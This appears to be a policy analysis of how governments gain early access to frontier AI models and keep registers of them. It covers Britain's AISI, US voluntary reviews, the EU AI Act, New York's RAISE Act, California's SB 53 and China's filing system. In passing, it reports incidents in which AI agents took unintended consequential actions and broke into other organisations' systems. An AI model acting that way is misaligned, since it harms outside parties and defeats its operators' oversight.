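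Officials finalised the detailed framework for the order in August but did not publish it. It reportedly excludes open-weight models, although early access matters most for these. If testers find a flaw after launch, the developer can correct or withdraw a closed model, but not the copies of an open one that others have downloaded. One possible reason for the exclusion is that the government can download an open model itself once it is released.

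Next, on 29 September, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the United States is sticking to self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it also includes oversight by company boards.

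The joint commitment changes little about an institute's coverage. All six signatories are American companies already well known to the US government, and none of the reported commitments gives government testers a new right to see a model. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. The signatories do include Meta and Nvidia, which were not in either round of CAISI agreements, and audits and board oversight could improve how the six companies manage their models. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

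Something like the June framework appears to be in use now. When the White House asked companies in September to let American agencies review models first, a senior official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. That implies regular reviews by then. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether those reviews follow its terms, which models they cover or how long they take.

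How voluntary the reviews are is also debatable. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. By mid-June Mythos and Fable were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States, as the minister told the Lords. No law obliges a developer to submit its next model to American testers, but a developer that has watched the government shut off its own or a rival's products will think hard before declining.

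The administration has since moved a little further from a purely voluntary approach. On 9 October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). These reports would help the government learn about models that have already been involved in incidents, but wouldn't give it early access to models.

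### How Britain lost access and got it back

Alarmed by the June controls, MPs on the Commons science committee warned in July that foreign governments or companies could cut British scientists off from important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). AISI had by then tested the two Anthropic models affected, so the risk to its own testing was still hypothetical.

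In September, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 but did not give it to AISI. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Press reports suggested that AISI would not get these models either. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had held a model back.

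Two days later, Politico reported the reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' account of the report, American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. They were still not required to, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

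Britain lost little of its ability to track the general trend. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by about 8% in 17 days, and AISI could catch up by testing the models later. The loss was much more serious for testing before release. AISI knew the names and makers of all four models, but if the reports were right, it tested none of them before release.

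### What MPs recommended and why ministers resisted

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and said that voluntary cooperation had made its work possible. But the committee found that this cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

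The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. Several others affect what AISI can see. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, too few controls on internal deployment and training, and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases and better whistleblower protection. It called for targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention, among other measures, but thought none would be enough alone.

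Incident reporting currently depends on goodwill. In several cases over the summer of 2026, AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Parliament heard about them because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported them, as Narayan told MPs. If another developer had a similar incident and kept quiet, British officials might never find out.

*Guardrails for growth* also mentions the main difficulty with its proposal, which is that the most advanced models mostly come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it can't easily force a Californian company to hand over an unreleased model that the company may never sell there, particularly if the White House has asked the company not to.

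The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, based his objection on this point. On 6 December he told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step. Constantin, who quotes the interview, adds that Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Reynolds said that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away.

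The debate tends to conflate two kinds of access. Reynolds was talking about Britain's access to frontier models. British organisations mostly get advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services from foreign companies, as Business Quarter points out in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), so a developer that disliked a British law could withdraw its products. Officials have a narrower fear, reported by the Guardian and repeated by Constantin, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created.

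It seems more plausible to me that companies would withdraw early access than that they would leave the British market, because they would lose customers by leaving but nothing by withdrawing access.

 

What happened in September also weakens the argument that avoiding legislation protects access. Britain had passed no such law, and AISI still lost early access because of a decision in Washington. A British statute would probably not have prevented the loss either, because it would have left OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in the United States, choosing between a British legal duty and an American request. The EU, which can already demand information and access from providers of general-purpose models, has a much larger market to bargain with.

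Other senior figures want more than Reynolds does. The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter, she included open-weight models and compared the proposal to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

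The government has not ruled out compulsion either. In September the AI minister wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A discretionary power is easier to reconcile with Reynolds's position than a duty to test every model, since ministers could choose never to use it against a company that cooperates. Ministers would still have to decide what to do if an American company refused.

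### Speed and trust against selection

Voluntary testing needs little or no legislation, so AISI could start work soon after its launch in 2023 and change its tests whenever the models changed. A law passed that year might have described the wrong risks.

Trust may matter more than speed, because a developer has reason to show its unfinished safeguards to testers who will help repair them, but to involve its lawyers if the same testers can fine it. OpenAI's work with the two institutes in 2025 went well beyond what a simple legal duty to submit a model would require. Access this deep can reveal faults that a larger number of shallow tests would miss, but outside evaluators don't typically get it.

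However, companies decide for themselves whether to take part, and the ones that do are unlikely to be representative. They tend to be large, famous and already in contact with the government. They may also be more careful than the rest, since a company that expects an embarrassing result has the least reason to submit its model.

Test results from voluntarily submitted models can be misleading about the rest. Suppose there are 100 models, and developers submit 20 of them. Testers find serious flaws in two of the 20, or 10%. If 40% of the other 80 have similar flaws, the true total is 34 out of 100. An institute that reported the 10% figure as a finding about AI in general would understate the true rate by a factor of more than three, and testing more models from the same companies would not correct the error.

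Voluntary testing could also be biased toward the most dangerous models, because the companies that submit models make many of the most capable ones, which may be the most dangerous if their safeguards fail. For a government worried mainly about the most advanced AI, testing a few famous developers thoroughly may be a better use of staff than testing a random sample of all developers. This argument holds as long as the most dangerous models come from companies that cooperate. It gets weaker as capable open-weight models spread, and it fails if a developer that has never spoken to an institute catches up.

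Cooperative companies can also choose which models to submit. Larkfield can submit Heron and withhold its engineers' model, and the institute's records would still show Larkfield as a full participant. An institute could reduce this problem by asking each company to list its most capable models, including internal ones, and mark which it had submitted. The company could refuse or leave something out, but giving a false list is riskier for it than saying nothing about a model.

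Publishing refusals would also help. In 2024, MPs asked for the names of companies that had denied access, and releasing those names would need no new law. An outsider who sees no test result for a model can't tell whether the developer refused, the institute never asked, or the two sides agreed to keep the result private. A public record of requests and answers would let outsiders tell these cases apart, but only for developers the institute knew to ask.

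## How much do laws that make frontier developers notify the government cover?

A legal duty to notify should reach developers that voluntary testing misses, because a company can't decline. On paper, the EU's duty covers every developer that offers a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the Union, which in mid-2025 meant up to 12 companies. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a threshold ten times higher and probably covers about five companies, all well known. In both places, developers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and the authorities have few ways to check developers they don't already know about.

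The table compares these two laws with California's, which relies on publication, and with a federal duty that lasted from October 2023 to January 2025.

| | EU AI Act | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 | US executive order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notify | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody has to register; frontier developers must publish | Developers of very large models; owners of large computing clusters |
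| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or equivalent capability | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| When | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing the model will | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state, then every two years | On releasing a model | Continuously, including plans |
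| What they disclose | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Facts about the model; large developers add risk assessments | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, test results |
| Who sees it | The Commission; the public, through a list of models | The Department of Financial Services; the public, through a list of companies | The public | The Department of Commerce |
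| Penalty for silence | Designation by the Commission; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day, plus up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million per violation | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |

### When a developer must tell the Commission

The two-week notification period starts when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the company learns that it will. Larkfield's main training run for Heron takes 39 days and passes that threshold on about day 29. Under the first trigger alone, the company could wait until day 43, four days after the run had finished. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which contains the Act's explanatory text, notes that developers plan such runs well ahead and allocate the computing power in advance. Larkfield knew the size of the run when it reserved 10,000 chips, so the Commission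 should hear about Heron before training starts or soon after.

The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Larkfield can attach arguments that Heron, despite its size, does not pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. If the Commission agrees, the strictest duties stop applying once it tells Larkfield. If it disagrees, those duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so Larkfield gains nothing by drawing out a weak case. Even if the argument succeeds, the Commission still knows that Heron exists. The Commission therefore probably knows privately about more models than the strictest rules cover.

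Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the duty to notify. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the Act's other requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The biggest temporary gap is older models. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that went on the market before 2 August 2025. All 33 models on Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025, came out before the cut-off, so for now the duty covers only newer models. The delay matters little for OpenAI or Google, which replace their models every few months, but more for a developer that released one large model in early 2025 and has published nothing since.

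### The public list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would be the closest thing in any of these laws to a public inventory of frontier models.

It isn't clear that the list exists. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to its guidelines on the rules but not to a list, and its FAQs don't mention one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. When the AI Accountability Lab classed GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as models with systemic risk in August, it argued from their size and technical advances, which suggests that it couldn't look them up.

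Without a public list of models, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has notified the Commission, persuaded it that the model is harmless, or said nothing. If there were a list, a rival company or a university researcher might well notice a missing model.

Developers' notices go to the AI Office under the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules, and Article 52 does not entitle foreign institutes such as Britain's AISI to see them. Britain has no equivalent duty to notify, so AISI would probably learn more about undeclared frontier models from a published EU list than it does from any British source.

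### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained the power to demand information on 2 August 2026 and used it on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters.

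The Commission did not name the recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, make this doubtful. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen cites another report that most letters went to companies with no informal contact with the Office.

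There were two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked:

- how they stop people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

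The Office's requests could have revealed undeclared models at companies it already knew, but not developers it had never heard of, because it had to know where to send each letter. The reported questions were about how companies behave, so the requests were not a census of models. Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A company that answers has to take a position on that in writing, and it risks a fine if the answer is misleading.

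The letters show that the Office keeps its own working list of more than 30 names, including companies that had ignored earlier questions. That is at least two and a half times the number of developers that Epoch found with models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. The Office seems to be building an inventory of providers through its own inquiries, with notification as only one source. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints, and businesses that build on other companies' models.

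Regulators can lack important information even about developers they know well. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the two developers that European officials watch most closely. In October the EU AI Office sent both companies requests about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had caused harm.

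### What happens to a developer that says nothing

If the Commission learns of an unreported model that poses systemic risk, it can formally designate it as such, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The developer then takes on the strictest duties and must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

Designation is a sensible remedy when a developer has miscounted its compute or hopes to avoid attention. But the Commission has to learn of the model first, and it has not treated the supporting rules as urgent. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal document listed the criteria for designation among the measures to de-prioritise. The Act already contains criteria, including a model's size and its number of users, so the Commission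 can designate models without further rules. More detailed criteria would make its decisions easier to predict and probably harder to challenge.

The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a company for breaking the main rules, refusing access, or giving incomplete answers. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission sends a second, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

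Just after Parliament approved the EU AI Act, Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to conduct inspections or interviews in most cases, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms. To check how much compute a training run used, officials have to ask the company, because they can't enter a data centre and read the logs. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) mentions Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. This would help with laboratories the EU already knows about, but it wouldn't help officials find others.

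The Commission may also be slow to punish anyone. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's rules taking effect, then pursued other large companies, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

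### New York's register of companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, comes closest to creating a register in the ordinary sense. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. From January, every "large frontier developer" must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the department will publish a list of those that have filed.

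New York's law covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that the law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

Larkfield would not have to file for Heron, which would need more than seven times as much training compute to cross New York's threshold. If Larkfield's next model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the company had earned $400 million the year before, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 72 hours, but it would stay off the list. A start-up that had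 raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything would be in the same position, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

The revenue test is poorly suited to frontier AI. It spares small firms some paperwork, which is a reasonable aim for most business regulation, but training a model with more than 10^26 operations is so expensive that few of the firms spared can be small in any sense that matters for safety. Any of them could easily fill in a form with its name, address and owners.

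The statement covers the company's business names, offices, contacts and main owners, but it doesn't describe any models. A privately held company has to identify everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An official would learn from the finished list that Google is a frontier developer, but not how many frontier models it has.

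A more informative part of the law requires large developers to send the office a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are confidential, but the office can pass them to other government bodies. An institute that received them would learn something about models it can't see from outside, though only from the developer's own account.

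The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue that brings a company under the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million more for a first violation. A company of this size is more likely to file because its investors and customers would notice its absence from the list than because of these penalties. Registered companies may notice too, because they share the office's running costs and each new registrant lowers the others' bills.

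### Publication in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. The California law doesn't require a disclosure statement or create an official list of developers.

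Anyone can compile an unofficial list from the companies' websites. It would be better than New York's register in one respect, because the published reports name the models. But if a company hasn't published a report, a reader can't tell whether it has broken the law or is below the threshold. New York's register has the same problem with companies that have never filed.

A developer that counts only its largest training run could honestly but wrongly conclude that California's law doesn't apply to it. Huxiu notes that California adds the compute used for retraining to the total. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 3 × 10^25 in later stages is therefore a frontier model, although neither amount would cross the threshold alone.

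Both state laws may be short-lived. DWT expects them to be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

### The federal duty that President Trump repealed

The United States briefly had a national duty to notify that was broader than either state's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies, whatever their revenue, report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share their safety test results.

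The order's most useful feature for an inventory was a second duty, which required anyone who owned a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It applied to clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster like that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or about a month at a realistic speed. Officials would have had a list of models from developers and a list of clusters from their owners, and could have asked about any cluster that didn't match a declared model. The EU, New York and California rely only on developers to report.

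In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had never voted on the duty to report, so the president could end it alone. Since then federal officials have depended mainly on voluntary arrangements that CAISI negotiates.

Bills in Congress could restore some legal requirements on developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. This would produce a register of developers only if they also had to declare themselves. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation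 Act of 2025, comes closer to creating a register. It would forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme, which would then have a list of participants. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

### What share of developers the laws can reach

The next table applies the two thresholds to Epoch's counts from 2025 and to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. The figures are upper limits because they assume that every developer operates where the law applies and obeys it.

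| What is counted | Above the EU threshold (10^25) | Above the New York and California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | 33 of 33 | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, forecast for the end of 2026 | 77 of 77 | 24 of 77 (31%) |
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, mid-2025 | 33 of at least 324 (10%) | 2 of at least 324 (under 1%) |

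The EU's scores in the first three rows are perfect by definition because those rows count only what is above its own threshold. The last row better shows what share of general-purpose models the Commission hears about through notification. The other 90% still have to meet some of the Act's rules if they are on the EU market, but their developers don't have to notify the Commission about them.

In mid-2025, the two developers that met the compute threshold in New York's law were xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta have probably met it since, given the size of their latest models. All five should also meet the revenue threshold, xAI partly because SpaceX now owns it. A Chinese developer would also have to file if it met both thresholds and offered its model in the state.

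New York's list should cover most of the AI that the state's residents encounter, even with only five companies on it, because three of them make the models behind nearly every widely used agent. But every AI safety institute already knows these five names. The register will give officials a legal address and the owners' names for each company, and a false declaration will be punishable, but officials probably won't learn of any developer they hadn't already heard of.

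The EU's lower threshold covers companies that regulators know less about, which makes its notices more valuable. But the threshold could change. Experts and national governments have urged the Commission to update it, and tens of models were likely to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would spare the AI Office a lot of paperwork about unremarkable models, but the EU's compulsory notices would then cover roughly the same companies that New York will list. It might be better to keep the duty to notify at 10^25 FLOP, where it is a small burden on developers, and apply the expensive safety duties only to more advanced models.

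The number of developers that notify the Commission is unknown. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice, but it doesn't give a figure. The nearest public evidence is about compliance with a related duty to publish a summary of training data. The AI Accountability Lab thought providers had neglected this duty for about a third of models. It was particularly concerned about Chinese providers because observers had compared some of their recent models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the larger American ones.

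Compliance with notification may be better than that, because a confidential notice to the Commission is less awkward than a public document that copyright lawyers will read, and fewer companies have to send one. But a company with no office in Europe and little revenue there has weak reasons to notify or publish. Large, well-known developers can also delay. In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

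### How far the laws depend on honest self-classification

Under all these laws, the developer counts its own compute and is the first to decide whether it is above the threshold. In November, The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies claim about their compute and test results.

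Notification of the largest models hardly depends on developers' honesty. Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the EU threshold, so OpenAI could not plausibly claim that the model is below it. Models close to the threshold are harder to judge, such as the 22 that Epoch could not confidently place below it. If all 22 were above it, and their developers had not notified the Commission while everyone else had, the Commission would have heard about 33 of 55 models, or 60%. Outside estimates are too rough to settle these cases, so the Commission would need the developers' own records.

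Providers of most closed models must keep technical documentation that covers the training process and the computing resources used, and give it to the AI Office on request. This documentation is a useful check on a company that claims to be just below the threshold for notification, but only if the office requests it.

The check is weaker for open-weight models. A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to keep this documentation for the authorities or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk, which depends largely on how much compute was used to train the model. So a foreign developer that wrongly puts its open model below 10^25 FLOP would also treat itself as exempt from appointing a representative and from keeping the records that would expose the mistake. The Commission can still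 ask for the compute figure, but the developer may not reply.

Officials can partly make up for this when a model is open. Anyone can count a published model's parameters, and if the developer also discloses the amount of training data, the rule of thumb gives a decent estimate of the compute. A closed model from an uncooperative foreign developer is much harder to classify. Officials would have to infer its compute from test scores, or use the power to designate it for its capabilities, which doesn't require knowing the compute.

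## How complete are registers of AI systems already in use?

Auditors who have checked registers of AI in use have found large gaps, even when a government only had to list its own systems. China's compulsory register of generative AI services had about 870 entries at the end of April 2026. The EU is creating a database of high-risk systems, but companies won't have to use it until December 2027. The American, British and Dutch governments publish lists of the AI their agencies use. Those lists are the best evidence on how complete a register can be, because auditors can ask an agency what it is running and compare the answer with its entries.

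### What a company files in China

If Larkfield were a Chinese company and wanted to offer Heron to the public as a chatbot, it would have to file twice, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. It would submit the algorithm filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the generative AI filing to the regulator's provincial branch. A video app that only recommends clips needs just the algorithm filing.

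Algorithm filing began in China in March 2022 under rules covering the recommendation algorithms used in news feeds, short videos, search results and online shopping. According to the law firm Han Kun, a provider must file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the duty to companies that supply the underlying technology. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, a provider gives its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of the risks.

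The generative AI filing does include testing. Providers submit a security assessment that covers their training data and the model's answers to a bank of test questions. Officials can also question the model themselves through a test account. The first technical standard for these assessments, issued in 2024, listed 31 risks and required at least 2,000 questions. Most of the risks concern what a chatbot might write, such as banned political content, discrimination or someone's private information. Heron could pass and still be good at breaking into computer networks, so an AI safety institute would learn little from the result about the dangers it mainly studies.

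Larkfield's customers would only have to register their applications with the local regulator, as long as the model they built on had already completed its filing. A notice from Beijing, carried by 智通財經 (2025), requires such applications to display the model's name and filing number prominently. This helps with an inventory by linking each product to a model. If testers found a serious flaw in Heron, officials could look for every registered application with Heron's number.

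### How many services are on the Chinese register

The regulator announces new filings every month or two, and the totals have grown quickly.

| End of | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | — |
| August 2024 | 188 | — |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| July 2025 | More than 490 | — |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

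Cui (2025) gives the figures for services up to July 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives both totals for that December. The figure of 105 applications is the December total minus the 330 registered during 2025. The last row adds the regulator's two announcements since then. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert also recorded 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. The row assumes that nobody has withdrawn a service.

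Beijing accounted for 209 of the 748 services at the end of 2025. The register includes many small and specialised models that no compute threshold would cover. The regulator publishes the names, so AISI or CAISI can see which Chinese companies offer generative AI to the public, including those that have never shown either institute a model.

The totals show how many providers have filed, but there is no good count of how many should have. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 generative AI companies started in China in those six months. Many of these companies will never launch anything, and others will sell only to businesses, so dividing 868 by 55,000 would not give a compliance rate. Still, with only 530 applications on the register, a good number of consumer products are probably missing.

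The law also deliberately leaves out many AI systems. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. A bank that runs its own model for its staff would not need to file, nor would a laboratory that sells only to foreign customers. Even a service offered to the public needs to file only if it could influence opinion or mobilise people, though regulators can read that condition broadly.

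Larkfield's fourth model, which only its engineers use, would therefore stay off the Chinese register, however capable it was. Officials also get little warning from the register about models under development, because a company files when a model is nearly ready to launch. The Chinese government may well know more about its leading laboratories from other sources.

### Who will have to register in the EU

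The EU's database covers a narrower range of products. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it does certain sensitive work, such as choosing between job applicants, marking students, deciding who gets welfare benefits or helping the police. Article 49 requires the provider of such a system to register itself and the system in the database before putting it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still applies to providers wherever they are based, so an American company selling recruitment software in Germany has to register too.

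Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private companies that use them don't have to. If 300 private employers bought the same recruitment software, the database would list the software once and none of the employers. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The database excludes high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

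The 2024 text of the Act doesn't require providers to name the underlying general-purpose model when they register a system, though a provider might mention it when describing how the system works. If providers didn't, an institute that found a dangerous flaw in Heron couldn't use the EU database to find the high-risk products built on it. Chinese officials could find such products using their filing numbers.

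### The dispute over systems that providers judge exempt

A system that does sensitive work can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses little risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The tutoring app built on Heron is high-risk if it marks coursework, but its maker might decide that it only checks spelling and layout before a teacher does the marking, and so qualifies for the exemption. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the maker would avoid the strict duties but would still have to register the app and summarise its reasons.

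On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this second kind of registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2025). In the proposal, which the Council of the EU published, the Commission presents the change as a way to reduce the burden on these providers. There is a reasonable case for it, since a provider that really is exempt gets nothing from filling in the form, and a database full of spelling checkers could make the risky systems harder to find.

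Campaigners thought the saving was far too small to justify the loss. *Transparency isn't red tape, it's accountability*, a post supporting an appeal by 60 civil society groups, put the saving at €100 per company. The campaigners argued that companies could avoid registering high-risk systems simply by declaring them low-risk.

The campaigners were right about the main point, that a wrong self-assessment would leave no record. Suppose there are 1,000 systems in the sensitive areas. Providers accept that 700 are high-risk and claim the exemption for the other 300, wrongly in 60 cases. If all 300 have to be registered, officials can check a random 50, expect to find about ten mistakes, and estimate that a fifth of the claims are wrong. If the 300 don't have to be registered, the database will list 700 of the 760 high-risk systems, or 92%, but officials won't be able to calculate that figure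 because they will have no list of exempted systems to sample.

Providers would still have had to write down their reasons and hand them over on request, but officials can't ask about a product they don't know exists.

Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register exempt systems but simplified the form. According to Digital Policy Alert, they reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June (*Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). Officials will be able to check companies that claim an exemption, but they will still miss any company that doesn't realise its product does sensitive work, because it won't register.

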